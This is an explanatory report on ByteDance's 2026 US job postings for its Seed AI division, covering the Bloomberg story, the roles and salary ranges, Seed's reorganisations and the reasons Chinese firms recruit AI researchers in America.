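# ByteDance's 2026 recruitment for its Seed AI team in the United States

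## The February 2026 report and the company behind it

ByteDance is a Beijing-based technology company that Americans know mainly for the short-video app TikTok. In February 2026 it was advertising nearly 100 jobs in the United States with Seed, its AI research division. The news agency Bloomberg reported the openings on 19 February. Bloomberg Law's *ByteDance Building Out Artificial Intelligence Team in US* (2026) is the agency's own edition of the story, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted under the same headline.

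Bloomberg found the positions on ByteDance's careers page. They were in San Jose, Los Angeles and Seattle, where TikTok also has large offices. Some involved "producing international data" for ByteDance's large language models, which read and write text. Others involved the company's text, image and video generators. Seed also wanted researchers to work on human-like AI, and scientists to build models for drug discovery and design. Bloomberg did not say how many positions were in each city or involved each kind of work.

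These were advertised jobs, and Bloomberg did not say how many people were hired. The two numbers can differ widely, because one posting may lead to no hire, one hire, or several if the company keeps the advertisement open and hires every good candidate. Postings can also stay online after they are out of date. ByteDance Seed's website featured a student research job with a 2025 start on a page that already listed Seed 2.0, a family of models from February 2026.

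On 23 February, *ByteDance expands hiring for US AI team*, a short item on the Asian business news site KrASIA, blurred this distinction by saying that ByteDance was "recruiting nearly 100 US-based staff". That wording suggests a hundred new employees, but Bloomberg had not counted any hires. Bloomberg's phrase "hiring push" also goes a little further than its evidence. The story does not say how many American jobs Seed had advertised a month or a year earlier, and without that figure it is hard to tell a push from ordinary recruitment.

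ByteDance did not answer Bloomberg's questions about the postings, although a spokesperson did reply by email about Hollywood's complaints over the company's new video model. The explanation that ByteDance was hiring for these jobs to compete with the leading American AI companies therefore comes from Bloomberg, not from ByteDance. It is a reasonable explanation, because five days earlier AFP's *All-in on AI* (2026) had described ByteDance as open about wanting to repeat TikTok's international success with AI.

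### ByteDance

Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded ByteDance in March 2012, in a four-bedroom apartment. According to the history on the company's website, one of its first products was Toutiao, a news app launched that August. Toutiao used algorithms to pick stories for each reader, and ByteDance then applied the method to video. It launched Douyin in China in September 2016 and TikTok, its counterpart for other countries, in May 2017. In November 2017 it bought musical.ly, a lip-syncing app, and merged it into TikTok the following August. The company also owns the video editor CapCut, the virtual reality brand Pico and the game Mobile Legends: Bang Bang.

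ByteDance offers many of its products in two versions, one for China and one for other countries. Douyin's overseas counterpart is TikTok, and the workplace app Feishu's is Lark. Among its AI products, the chatbot Doubao has an overseas version called Dola (formerly Cici), and the image and video app Jimeng has one called Dreamina. ByteDance therefore needs people who know foreign markets, which helps explain the phrase "international data" in the postings.

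ByteDance is a private company, and its ownership is more international than its management. Its parent is registered in the Cayman Islands. Investors outside China hold about 60 per cent, employees about 20 per cent, and the founders and Chinese investors the rest. Zhang handed the post of chief executive to Liang in 2021 but controls more than half of the votes. Liang also chairs the board, whose other four members include Arthur Dantchik of the American trading firm Susquehanna and William Ford of the American investor General Atlantic. In 2021 a Chinese state-owned fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, and a government official took a seat on that subsidiary's board.

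Caixin's *In Depth* (2026), a long article in a Chinese business magazine, values the company at $550 billion. ByteDance claims on its website to have over 150,000 employees in nearly 120 cities but gives no date for the count, and an estimate for 2025 is closer to 120,000. A hundred more people would increase either total by less than 0.1%, so if the postings matter, it is because of the kind of work and the country.

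ByteDance already leads consumer AI in China. It released Doubao in August 2023, and the app was the country's most-downloaded AI chatbot for most of 2025, according to Bloomberg's research arm. Caixin puts its monthly users at 227 million in December 2025. The research firm QuestMobile counted 382 million for the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026). That was more than the combined total for Doubao's two nearest rivals, Alibaba's Qwen (167 million) and DeepSeek (130 million).

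Other counts are higher, mostly because they measure something different. In *AI App半年考*, a half-year review in the Beijing News, 杜 and 罗 (2026) report 528 million monthly users for June 2026, but they count visitors to the Doubao website as well as users of the app. Daily use, a stricter measure than monthly use, has grown just as clearly. AFP reported more than 100 million daily users in February, and by September the app had passed 200 million, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026).

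The lead looked somewhat less safe in February, the month of Bloomberg's story. Chinese technology companies were spending heavily on Lunar New Year promotions, and Qwen grew from 72 million monthly users in January to 322 million in February, according to the Beijing News figures. It fell back below 200 million after the promotions ended.

According to AFP, Doubao's models process more than 50 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. Google said in October 2025 that it handled over 1.3 quadrillion a month, or roughly 43 trillion a day. The two figures are in the same range, but they are some months apart and the companies may count tokens differently, so they don't show which company was ahead. AFP found Doubao less prominent outside China than DeepSeek or Qwen, and the contrast with its size at home made the American job postings news to many readers.

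### Seed and its models

ByteDance set up Seed in 2023, and the division has laboratories in China, Singapore and the United States. An advertisement for a job in San Jose, ByteDance's *Research Scientist in Large Language Model (LLM)-Seed*, gives the division's aim as "artificial general intelligence", which usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. It lists four fields of research: multimodal language models, which handle images or sound as well as text; generated media, such as pictures and video; AI for Science, the group that builds models for biology, chemistry and physics; and robotics. In October 2026, Seed added a safety team called Alignment & Preparedness and began looking for 10 researchers worldwide, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

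Seed's work reaches the public through other parts of ByteDance. The San Jose advertisement says its technology powers more than 50 "application scenarios", a loose term that could include features as well as whole products. It lists examples such as Doubao, Dola, Jimeng and TRAE, a program for writing software with AI. Another advertisement, ByteDance's *Research Scientist in Code Generation, Seed-PhD Graduates*, adds Coze, a tool for building chatbots. Business customers reach the models through two ByteDance services, Volcano Engine and BytePlus. The name "Doubao" can be confusing because ByteDance also uses it as a brand for the models behind the chatbot, and the San Jose advertisement introduces the whole division under the heading "About Doubao (Seed)".

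One research division can supply so many products because it builds foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. The same language model, with some adjustment, can power a chatbot, a coding assistant and a customer service tool. Most of the cost and difficulty is in building the shared model, and improving it can improve every product that uses it.

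Training a language model of this kind has two main stages, and Seed recruits for both. In the first, pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. This penalty is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so the material can run to trillions of tokens. The resulting model has learned a great deal of language and fact and can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions.

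Post-training teaches the pre-trained model that habit, using far less data, chosen for a purpose. In instruction tuning, the model learns from sample requests paired with good answers. In preference alignment, people or another AI model compare several answers to the same request, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers can also give the model mathematics or programming problems, check its solutions automatically and reward the correct ones. In the San Jose advertisement, ByteDance asks for instruction tuning and preference alignment by name and lists reasoning, code and mathematics as abilities to improve.

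Pre-training and post-training call for somewhat different people. ByteDance's *Research Scientist, LLM Pretraining (Seed-LLM)* (2026) advertises a pre-training job. For post-training, Seed's website offered PhD students a place in "reward modeling", which means training a separate model to score answers in place of a human judge. Data from outside China can serve either stage. Pre-training needs text in the languages of the intended users, and post-training needs examples and judgements from people who know what those users consider a good answer.

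### From the TikTok deal to the report

The postings might have passed without remark in another month. They came to light at the end of a crowded four weeks:

- On 22 January 2026 ByteDance closed the deal that handed control of TikTok's American business to a joint venture led by American investors. ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 per cent, as reported in Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026).
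- On 12 February Seed published ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), the announcement of a model that generates video with sound. Film studios accused ByteDance of infringing their copyrights within days. An image model, Seedream 5.0, came out the same month.
- On 14 February Seed followed with new language models, in ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026). It presented them as suited to long practical tasks such as scientific research and software development.
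- On 19 February Bloomberg reported the American job postings.

For more than five years, American politicians had treated ByteDance as a social media problem, fearing that it could collect data on Americans through TikTok or tilt what the app showed them in Beijing's favour. The company denied both. The deal was meant to end that dispute, and it covered TikTok and some related apps. The joint venture's statement, on Silver Lake's *In the news*, extends its safeguards to CapCut and the social app Lemon8. Seed, however, remained a division of ByteDance, and the jobs were listed on ByteDance's own careers page.

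Bloomberg's report came a week after ByteDance's video model had alarmed Hollywood. It showed that the company, which had just given up control of its best-known American business, was recruiting AI researchers in the same American cities. For political context, Bloomberg quoted Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, who had told a hearing in December that whoever had the best talent, chips and algorithms would win the AI race. ByteDance's research jobs in California and Washington state bear directly on the competition for talent.

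Seed was recruiting on the West Coast while TikTok's future in the United States was still unsettled, so the order of events does not show that the TikTok deal set off the recruitment. ByteDance advertised for a pre-training researcher in San Jose on one jobs site on 6 January, sixteen days before the deal closed, and the student job on Seed's website, for Seattle or San Jose, had a start date in 2025.

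## What the job postings asked for and what they paid

Bloomberg described nearly 100 openings in a few phrases, but the advertisements are far more specific. Many are still available on ByteDance's careers site or as copies on other jobs sites. Those with dates run from April 2025 to May 2026, so they show the kinds of work Seed advertises in the United States but are not the same list Bloomberg saw in February. Those that name a city are for jobs in San Jose or Seattle.

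### Language models and the systems that train them

The research scientist job in San Jose is the broadest of these. ByteDance wants someone who can work on almost any stage of building and running a language model. The team studies pre-training, post-training, memory, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and inference (running a finished model for its users). Candidates must program well in C/C++ or Python and be able to solve problems in training large models. ByteDance prefers people who have led influential projects or papers, but it doesn't require a degree or a minimum number of years of experience.

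Other San Jose postings cover narrower parts of the same work. In January 2026, for example, ByteDance sought a pre-training researcher to look for improvements and apply them "across models of different scales". Full-size training runs are too expensive for every experiment, so researchers usually try an idea on small models and then check whether the gain holds in larger ones.

ByteDance's *Research Scientist in LLM Foundation Models (reasoning, planning & agent)* (2025) is about models that work through hard problems in steps. One method is Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program tries several possible continuations, scores them and explores the promising ones further. The researcher would also create artificial training data and teach models to use tools and run code. ByteDance prefers candidates with experience in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.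 It describes the team's vision as building "a super intelligence system".

A separate San Jose posting, ByteDance's *Research Scientist* (2025), dated 31 October, covers model evaluation. The researcher would design benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), probe models for weaknesses and try to predict how well a model can perform at its best. The researcher would also help formalise definitions of artificial general intelligence, since a division with this aim needs some way to measure its progress. The posting requires only an ability to reason from first principles and a strong interest in evaluation methods, and it treats experience and publications as advantages.

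Bloomberg's phrase about human-like AI matches the postings for Seed Edge, Seed's programme for long-term research on general intelligence. ByteDance's Seattle posting for a *Research Scientist, Edge Research Project for General Intelligence* describes work on models that generate their own rewards, so they could keep learning without a person or program scoring every answer. It also lists long-term memory and tool use as topics, and applicants may propose their own. The minimum requirements are a bachelor's degree and solid research experience.

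Two other Seattle postings are for engineers. One of them, *Research Engineer*, has since closed. The job is to keep training runs going. A large model does not fit on one GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing, so engineers divide it among several. Tensor parallelism splits a single calculation across chips, pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the model on different chips, and sharding spreads out the parameters so that no chip has to store them all. A single slow or broken chip can then delay the rest, and the engineer has to detect such faults and find their cause. Candidates need C++, Python and a detailed knowledge of how the training software, the chips and the network affect one another. They would also take on-call shifts in a rota shared with colleagues abroad.

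The second posting, ByteDance's *Research Engineer* (2026), from 4 April, is for work on agents, AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps. The engineer would build closed environments where agents write and run code, and tests of how well they handle long tasks. ByteDance asks for a bachelor's degree, strong programming skills and experience building such systems.

### Biology and chemistry

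For its science jobs in San Jose, Seed mainly wants machine learning researchers. The *Research Scientist in Foundation Models for Science* would design proteins and predict structures, which means computing the three-dimensional shape of a protein or other molecular complex from its components. The researcher would also reproduce newly published methods, test them on public data and work with a drug discovery team. Candidates need Python, publications in machine learning and the right to work in the United States, but not a degree in biology.

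Applicants for ByteDance's Seattle job, *Research Scientist, Computational Biology (Seed AI-for-Science)*, need a PhD in a field such as structural biology, biophysics or drug design, and one to five years in industry or postdoctoral research. They should know programs for molecular dynamics, which simulates how atoms move, or for docking, which estimates how a possible drug fits into a protein. They should also have combined laboratory data with computation.

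The duties show why Seed wants such people. Many drugs work by binding to a protein, but a single predicted shape is not enough to tell whether a molecule will bind, because the protein may change shape or the bond may be too weak. ByteDance therefore lists sampling different shapes and estimating binding strength as problems for the new models, along with designing molecules from scratch.

### New graduates and students

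ByteDance advertises much of this work separately to people who are finishing a PhD. In one San Jose posting for graduates starting in 2026, ByteDance wants models that write code and "autogpt applications". AutoGPT was an experimental agent program that became famous in 2023, so some of the posting's text is probably a few years old. The *Research Scientist Graduate (Seed Model)* job, also in San Jose, covers multimodal interaction and world models, which predict how an environment will change. For a graduate job in generative AI for science, ByteDance asks for almost the same skills as in its regular San Jose science posting. Graduates may apply for at most two jobs across ByteDance and its affiliates worldwide, and the company reviews applications as they arrive.

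ByteDance also lists temporary positions, including a research internship in Seed Edge for PhD students that pays $60 an hour. The internship covers the same research topics as the full-time job in Seattle.

### Salaries

Most of the postings list a base salary range. Three more postings, all from spring 2026, help with the comparison: the dated copy of the San Jose language model job that ByteDance advertised on a games jobs site; *Research Scientist Graduate (Seed-LLM)* (2026), for new PhDs; and *Research Scientist in Large Language Model (LLM)* (2026), for people with a bachelor's or master's degree. *Research Scientist in Large Language Model(Seed-LLM)* (2025) is the earlier copy of the language model job, and *Research Scientist, LLM Model Evaluation(Seed), PhD Graduates* lists a salary for evaluation work.

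| Job | City | Date of copy | Annual base salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | San Jose | November 2025 | $136,800–$359,720 |
| Language models | San Jose | April 2026 | $244,800–$450,000 |
| Reasoning and agents | San Jose | November 2025 | $208,800–$616,000 |
| Pre-training | San Jose | January 2026 | $208,800–$616,000 |
| Seed Edge | Seattle | No date | $212,800–$389,500 |
| Training reliability | Seattle | No date | $198,360–$416,100 |
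| Agent systems | Seattle | April 2026 | $232,560–$427,500 |
| Foundation models for science | San Jose | No date | $136,800–$359,720 |
| Computational biology | Seattle | No date | $177,688–$341,734 |
| Model evaluation, new PhDs, 2025 start | San Jose | No date | $194,000–$410,000 |
| Code generation, new PhDs, 2026 start | San Jose | No date | $187,040–$438,000 |
| Generative AI for science, new PhDs, 2026 start | San Jose | No date | $136,800–$259,200 |
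| Language models, new PhDs, 2027 start | Not given | April 2026 | $244,800–$450,000 |
| Language models, bachelor's or master's, 2027 start | Not given | April 2026 | $212,800–$387,600 |

Language model work pays better than science. The fairest comparison is between the two San Jose jobs for PhDs starting in 2026. The midpoint of the pay range is $312,520 for code generation, 58% higher than the $198,000 for science.

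ByteDance seems to have a common set of pay scales and to take 5% off in Seattle. The Seattle range for agent systems is exactly 95% of the San Jose range for language models from the same month. Both ends of the Seattle ranges for training reliability and computational biology are also exactly 95% of figures in San Jose postings. The scales are also wide. The top of the pre-training range, $616,000, is almost three times the bottom, so a candidate can tell little from it about what the company would offer.

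### Whether the pay rose

The two San Jose copies at the top of the table have pay midpoints of $248,260 and $347,400, a difference of 40%. That difference is evidence of a pay rise only if both copies are for the same job and the one with the lower pay came first.

The dates are fairly reliable. The copy offering lower pay appeared on the jobs site of Coatue, an investment firm, dated 6 November 2025, and the one offering higher pay is dated 16 April 2026. The first advertisement may be older than its November date, but it clearly came before the second. Another investor's site gives the same November date for the reasoning job, which suggests that both sites loaded a batch of listings that day.

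The job is probably the same too, but this is less certain because only the April copy has ByteDance's job code, A154704. The titles are nearly identical, and a third copy from ByteDance has the November text and salary under the April title. ByteDance rewrote the description between the November and April copies, dropping a preference for winners of programming competitions and adding memory and interpretability to the team's fields.

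An even older version of the posting, *Research Scientist in Large Language Model*, lists a range of $145,000–$355,000, with a midpoint of $250,000. It has no date, but it calls Doubao the most used app of its kind in China, so ByteDance must have written it after launching the app in August 2023. Advertised pay for this job therefore seems to have stayed about level for some time and then risen between November 2025 and April 2026.

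Most of the increase was at the bottom of the range, which rose by 79%, while the top rose by 25%. The April range for new PhDs is the same as for the regular post, whereas earlier PhD ranges for related work started below $200,000. This suggests the bottom didn't rise simply because ByteDance stopped considering junior candidates for the job.

The 40% figure can't be extended to all of Seed, because ByteDance was already offering up to $616,000 for the reasoning job in November, and its pre-training range was identical in January. Bloomberg's story also falls between the two dates, so the copies don't show which range ByteDance was advertising for the language model job in February. Old copies can also mislead, since the third one stayed online with the lower salary for more than six months.

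### The cost of 100 posts

A rough estimate of the annual base payroll for 100 such employees runs from $13.7 million at the lowest salary in the two ranges, $136,800, to $45 million at the highest, $450,000. At the midpoints, it would be $24.8 million for the November range and $34.7 million for the April one.

Pay can fall outside this range at either end. The pre-training and reasoning posts go well above $450,000, and an intern at $60 an hour would cost less than $136,800 even over a full year. The estimate also assumes one hire per posting, which nobody has established.

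ByteDance says that, on top of base pay, employees may receive bonuses and restricted stock units, which are shares that employees receive after a period of service. For a sought-after researcher, the shares can be worth far more than the salary. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) cites a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that ByteDance had recruited Guo Daya from its rival DeepSeek. Guo's total pay could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of stock options. If the report is right, he could earn more than the combined base salaries of 100 people at the bottom of the San Jose range. Guo was not recruited through these American postings, and few applicants to them could expect similar pay.

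These gaps make it hard to say whether Seed pays more or less than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A fair comparison would need the value of the shares on both sides and would have to match people of similar experience. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) compares required experience but not pay. On 23 June 2026, postings for technical staff at leading American AI companies required an average of 5.5 years of work experience. At six Chinese companies, including ByteDance, the average was 1.6 years, or 3.4 counting only postings that stated a figure.

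The Chinese companies' jobs were mostly in China, but Seed's American postings resemble them. The San Jose language model job has no minimum experience requirement, and the computational biology job requires at least one year. A pay range that includes beginners will start lower than one for people with five years of experience, even if both employers would pay the same person the same amount.

Seed also competes with companies outside the small group of leading AI developers. Zoom, the video-meeting company, advertises a *Research Scientist* job in San Jose and Seattle that covers post-training and reinforcement learning.

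### What a count of postings measures

Bloomberg's number is a count of separate advertisements on one careers page at one time, so it depends partly on how ByteDance divides up its advertising. In April 2026 the language model team had one posting for regular hires, another for new PhDs and a third for people with bachelor's or master's degrees. In May it added a fourth, ByteDance's *LLM Research Scientist Graduate (Seed)* (2026), for PhDs who could start that year. These would count as four postings however many people the team wanted to hire.

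Duplicate postings add to the confusion when a count includes sites other than ByteDance's own. The April job for new PhDs appeared on one investor's site under two titles, with the same description and salary. One copy was open, while the other, titled *Research Scientist in Large Language Model (LLM)*, was closed. Even Seattle postings contain a standard paragraph for applicants from Los Angeles County, so a keyword search for Los Angeles also returns jobs in Seattle.

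Counting job postings can also miss work a company is already doing. Epoch AI, the research group behind Wu and colleagues' article, warns in its newsletter version that a company with no postings in a field may already have an internal team there. The content of a posting is usually better evidence than the number of postings, because a company has to describe the skills it needs if it wants the right people to apply.

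A second count made in the same way as Bloomberg's would at least show a trend in Seed's American postings, but none has followed. The nearest is 虎嗅网's *字节跳动11187个社招岗位中AI相关4791个，占比42.8%* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site. On 5 October 2026 ByteDance's recruitment site listed 11,187 jobs for experienced candidates. A search for "AI" returned 4,791 of them, and 257 were for Seed. These figures are company-wide and exclude campus recruitment, so they cannot show whether the American total rose or fell after February. According to the analysis, AI's share of newly published jobs had grown from 33% to 55%, which suggests the company as a whole was shifting its recruitment towards AI.

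### When the recruitment began

Bloomberg's story, as reprinted in The Star, describes a "current job listing" seeking scientists to build "open, high-precision, generalizable models" that would lead to advances in biology and drug discovery. ByteDance had already used the same phrase, for the same purpose, in *Research Scientist Graduate (Computational Biology)* (2025), a Seattle posting from 17 June 2025, eight months before the story and seven months before the TikTok deal closed.

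The announcement of Seed Edge is older still. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that ByteDance was "launching" the programme and quoted its description of models with human-like learning abilities. ByteDance (2025) had used the same word and description in a San Jose posting on 18 April 2025, so Bloomberg's readers could easily have mistaken a ten-month-old programme for a new one.

The repeated wording shows that Seed was recruiting Americans or US-based scientists for drug discovery and general intelligence research well before ByteDance gave up control of TikTok's American business, so part of the recruitment cannot have been a response to the deal's completion. It does not show that a particular vacancy stayed open all that time, since companies reuse their advertisements.

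ByteDance kept recruiting after the story, as the postings from April and May show. The October search for safety researchers included San Jose as well as Beijing and Shanghai, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026). ByteDance has not said how many people it hired through any of these advertisements.

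## How Seed is organised and why it recruits in the United States

ByteDance has reorganised Seed several times since early 2025. Most of the changes gave more of the division's work to Wu Yonghui, whom the company hired from Google.

### Zhu Wenjia and Wu Yonghui

ByteDance opened an AI Lab in 2016, long before Seed, but much of the lab's work served existing products. Leiphone's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, a December 2026 profile of Seed, cites a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that only about 10 of the roughly 100 people working on language at the lab before 2023 studied large language models. Most of the others worked on translation and product improvements.

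When ByteDance set up Seed in 2023, it put Zhu Wenjia in charge. Zhu had joined the company in 2015 and been chief executive of Toutiao, its news app. A separate division, Flow, developed Doubao and other applications. ByteDance then looked for researchers around the world. From late 2023, its co-founder Zhang Yiming often met candidates himself, including some who had not finished their PhDs. In 2024 the company started Top Seed, a programme that offers some new PhDs at least a million yuan a year.

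Wu arrived in February 2025 from Google DeepMind, where he was a vice-president of research. He had joined Google in 2008, after a PhD at the University of California, Riverside, and had worked on search ranking, machine translation and the Gemini models. ByteDance was under pressure when it hired him, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*. DeepSeek's chatbot had overtaken Doubao in daily users in late January.

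Early reports disagreed about who led Seed. Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head* reported that Wu was replacing Zhu, while TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, described Zhu as still leading Seed and Wu as something like its chief scientist. ByteDance told Pandaily that Wu would concentrate on basic research and Zhu on applications, and that both would report to Liang Rubo, the chief executive.

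The split of staff favoured Wu from the start. The South China Morning Post found that several of Zhu's team leaders moved to Wu, including Li Hang, the director of the AI Lab, and Xiang Liang, who ran applied machine learning. The lab's remaining work on science, robotics and responsible AI moved into Seed around the same time, so the group behind the drug discovery postings existed before it joined Seed. In October 2025 ByteDance ended the ambiguity by having Zhu report to Wu.

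Wu began by individually interviewing more than 100 of the main researchers, according to LatePost's reporting in Leiphone. He found many talented people in groups that cooperated badly. ByteDance had often let several teams try different approaches to the same problem before choosing one. That is a sensible way to explore, but a large training run needs data, algorithms and computing systems from different teams, and a fault in any of them can delay the others.

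In response, Wu divided the research by how soon Seed would need the results. Base covers the training and delivery of current models, Focus covers the next generation, and Edge covers long-term research. ByteDance offers researchers in the Seed Edge jobs in Seattle and San Jose "long-cycle evaluation", which gives them more time before the company judges their results. Wu also had teams share data and code. Some teams that had met every three months began to report monthly, and some of the central teams met about every two weeks.

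Even after these changes, the training of a new Doubao model became unstable in the second half of 2025 as the model grew. Several teams spent about three months changing its design and data, and finished in time for a release before the Lunar New Year in February 2026. This instability may help explain why Seed advertises in Seattle for engineers who can keep training runs going.

### The August 2026 reorganisation

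In August 2026 ByteDance reorganised the foundation-model team, the most common subject of Seed's American language model job postings, into four departments. It added a fifth, for safety, in October. TMTPost's October commentary, *字节Seed大重组*, names the heads of all five departments.

| Department | Head | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain Data | Li Chenggang | Pre-training data for text, code, images and speech |
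| Horizon RL | Tang Shengyu | Reinforcement learning and reasoning |
| Product Posttrain-Work | Qin Yujia | Agents and office tasks, mainly for businesses |
| Product Posttrain-Chat | Zhu Wenjia | Conversation models for consumer products |
| Alignment & Preparedness (from October) | Yan Lin | Safety training, testing and monitoring |

All five report to Wu. Zhu, who once ran the whole division, now leads one of the five departments in its foundation-model team. His department is the renamed application team. Qin joined ByteDance through Top Seed in July 2024 and was running a department two years later.

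ByteDance mainly merged teams that did similar work on different kinds of material. Separate teams had prepared pre-training data for text, programming, vision and speech, and reinforcement learning had also been spread across several teams. A single model that handles all four kinds of material needs its data in one consistent collection, and the model of over 5 trillion parameters that Seed was reportedly discussing would need this too. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026), the Work department serves both Doubao and Dola, its overseas chatbot.

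TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) describes a data department separate from Seed, at the same level of the company and led by Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive. It grew out of a global data team from 2023 that had supported TikTok, Dola and Seed. Its staff find, generate and clean data for the foundation models and check the quality. This sounds close to the "international data" work in Bloomberg's story, so some of the work ByteDance advertised under Seed's name may now be done outside Seed.

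Businesses use Seed's models through a service called Volcano Ark. In November, ByteDance also moved the service's developers into Seed from its cloud business, Volcano Engine, but left the sales staff where they were, according to DoNews' *字节组织架构新调整*. The developers' leader, Wu Di, reports to Xiang Liang. Seed therefore now runs the technology behind a commercial service as well as doing research.

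### Seed's American staff

ByteDance has not published a headcount for Seed in the United States, and no reliable estimate exists. Seed's US job postings cover pre-training, reasoning, evaluation, agents, the systems that keep training running, Seed Edge, AI for Science and, since October, safety. The postings show which roles ByteDance wants to fill, but they are weaker evidence of its current staff.

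Even Seed's worldwide headcount is uncertain. Leiphone puts it at about 1,000 in December 2026, while Tech Buzz China's *WU Yonghui (吴永辉)* (2026), a profile from June, gives about 1,500. The two may define the division differently, since ByteDance keeps moving teams in and out of it. If each of the nearly 100 postings had led to one hire, the new staff would equal roughly 7 to 10% of Seed.

### Other Chinese companies in Silicon Valley

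ByteDance was building an AI team in California well before Bloomberg's story. In November 2024, the Financial Times article *Chinese tech groups build AI teams in Silicon Valley* reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan had been expanding their California offices in recent months. All three hoped to hire people from American rivals who could help them catch up in generative AI.

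Alibaba's effort is the best documented. It was recruiting a team in Sunnyvale, a few miles from San Jose, and had approached researchers, engineers and product managers with experience at OpenAI and the largest American technology companies. The Asia Business Daily's *China's IT Giants Invade Silicon Valley... The War for Talent Poaching* reports that an Alibaba recruiter told candidates the company planned to turn the team into a separate start-up. The team was expected to work on Accio, an AI search engine from Alibaba's international commerce business. A year later, Zhang (2025) still cited the Sunnyvale team as an example of Chinese recruitment in the area.

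### Possible reasons for recruiting in America

The best-supported reason for recruiting in the United States is the supply of researchers, because it explains so many of the jobs. In 2025, 34.2% of top AI researchers worked in the United States, according to a study by the think tank Carnegie China, summarised in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. A company that recruits only in China misses these people unless they are willing to move.

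Few foreign researchers seem willing to move to China. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one had made the opposite journey, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous research grants, but ByteDance can avoid the problem by hiring people where they already live.

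The same Carnegie study contains the best argument against this explanation. America's share of top researchers was 46.4% in 2022, and China's rose from 27.1% to 40.6% over the same three years. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Peking and Tsinghua universities now top the ranking of places where these researchers work. China now has more top researchers than America, so a general shortage there can't be why ByteDance recruits abroad. It may want to recruit from both countries.

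Experience explains Seed's American recruitment less well than the number of researchers does, because many of its postings there ask for little experience, much like the Chinese companies' postings that Epoch AI analysed. Experience matters more in senior appointments. Wu Yonghui had spent nearly 17 years at Google, and Jiang Lu, who joined ByteDance in 2024 to work on video, had been a leading researcher on Google's VideoPoet model. ByteDance was unlikely to find that background in its own AI Lab, which had about 10 language model researchers.

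Many researchers in Silicon Valley are Chinese. ponder's page for the Rest of World article *The Chinese whiz kids of Silicon Valley* describes Chinese researchers and founders as central to the AI boom there. A Beijing company may find it easier than most foreign employers to recruit from this group, but it has to compete with Meta and OpenAI.

TikTok's offices help explain ByteDance's choice of cities, because adding researchers is cheaper where a company already has buildings, managers and an established payroll. But Alibaba has no equivalent of TikTok and still chose Sunnyvale. The offices also don't explain why ByteDance wants the work done in the United States at all, since it has laboratories in China and Singapore.

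Products for users outside China, such as Dola, explain the "international data" jobs but not most of the detailed postings. Researching proteins or repairing training runs, for example, doesn't require knowing what Americans expect from a chatbot.

ByteDance may also recruit in California because its senior staff live there, but the evidence is thin. Tech Buzz China lists San Jose on Wu's profile, and its *ByteDance Doubao + Seed (豆包 / Seed)* places the organisation in "Beijing + Bay Area". However, the profile also labels Wu a "returnee", which normally means someone who has gone back to China, and includes a note that it needs more research. Even if Wu lives in San Jose, that can't be the original reason, because ByteDance was expanding its AI team in California in November 2024, three months before he arrived. Having a senior manager nearby could still make it easier to recruit and supervise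 people there.

Access to advanced AI chips may be another reason for ByteDance to have offices in the United States. In 2024 Chinese-owned companies there could still use these chips in American data centres, although Washington had banned their export to China, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese tech groups build AI teams in Silicon Valley*, a summary of the Financial Times article. But the article doesn't show that ByteDance chose its offices for this reason, and researchers can often use a data centre remotely.

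### Researchers who go to China

*The returnees* (Liu, 2026), a feature in Singapore's Business Times, describes the growing number of AI researchers who are returning to China. They have seen from DeepSeek's success that they don't need an American employer to do prominent work.

Returning researchers are only part of the change. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports on a study by researchers at Stanford and its Hoover Institution, who found that China now produces people who can build leading models without ever having studied, worked or published abroad, and also regains others who spent years at American institutions. They conclude that the United States can't close the gap with visa limits or export controls alone. Carnegie China likewise attributes much of the gain to researchers who chose to stay in China.

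This is consistent with the shortage of foreigners in the New York Times figure. China can employ more top researchers because it keeps those it trains and attracts some emigrants back, even if few foreigners move there. An American office is therefore most useful to ByteDance for reaching foreigners and Chinese researchers who have settled in the United States. The company can hire the rest in Beijing or Shanghai, as it did with Guo Daya from DeepSeek.

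### Departures from Seed

Seed also loses researchers to American companies. Seven core researchers had left in 2025 by November, according to GMT8 Press' *ByteSeed has seen another core member leave* (2025). Qiao Siyuan, from the language model team, went to Meta, and Jiang Lu went to Apple after less than two years at ByteDance. Tian Zhi, from the visual model team, also left.

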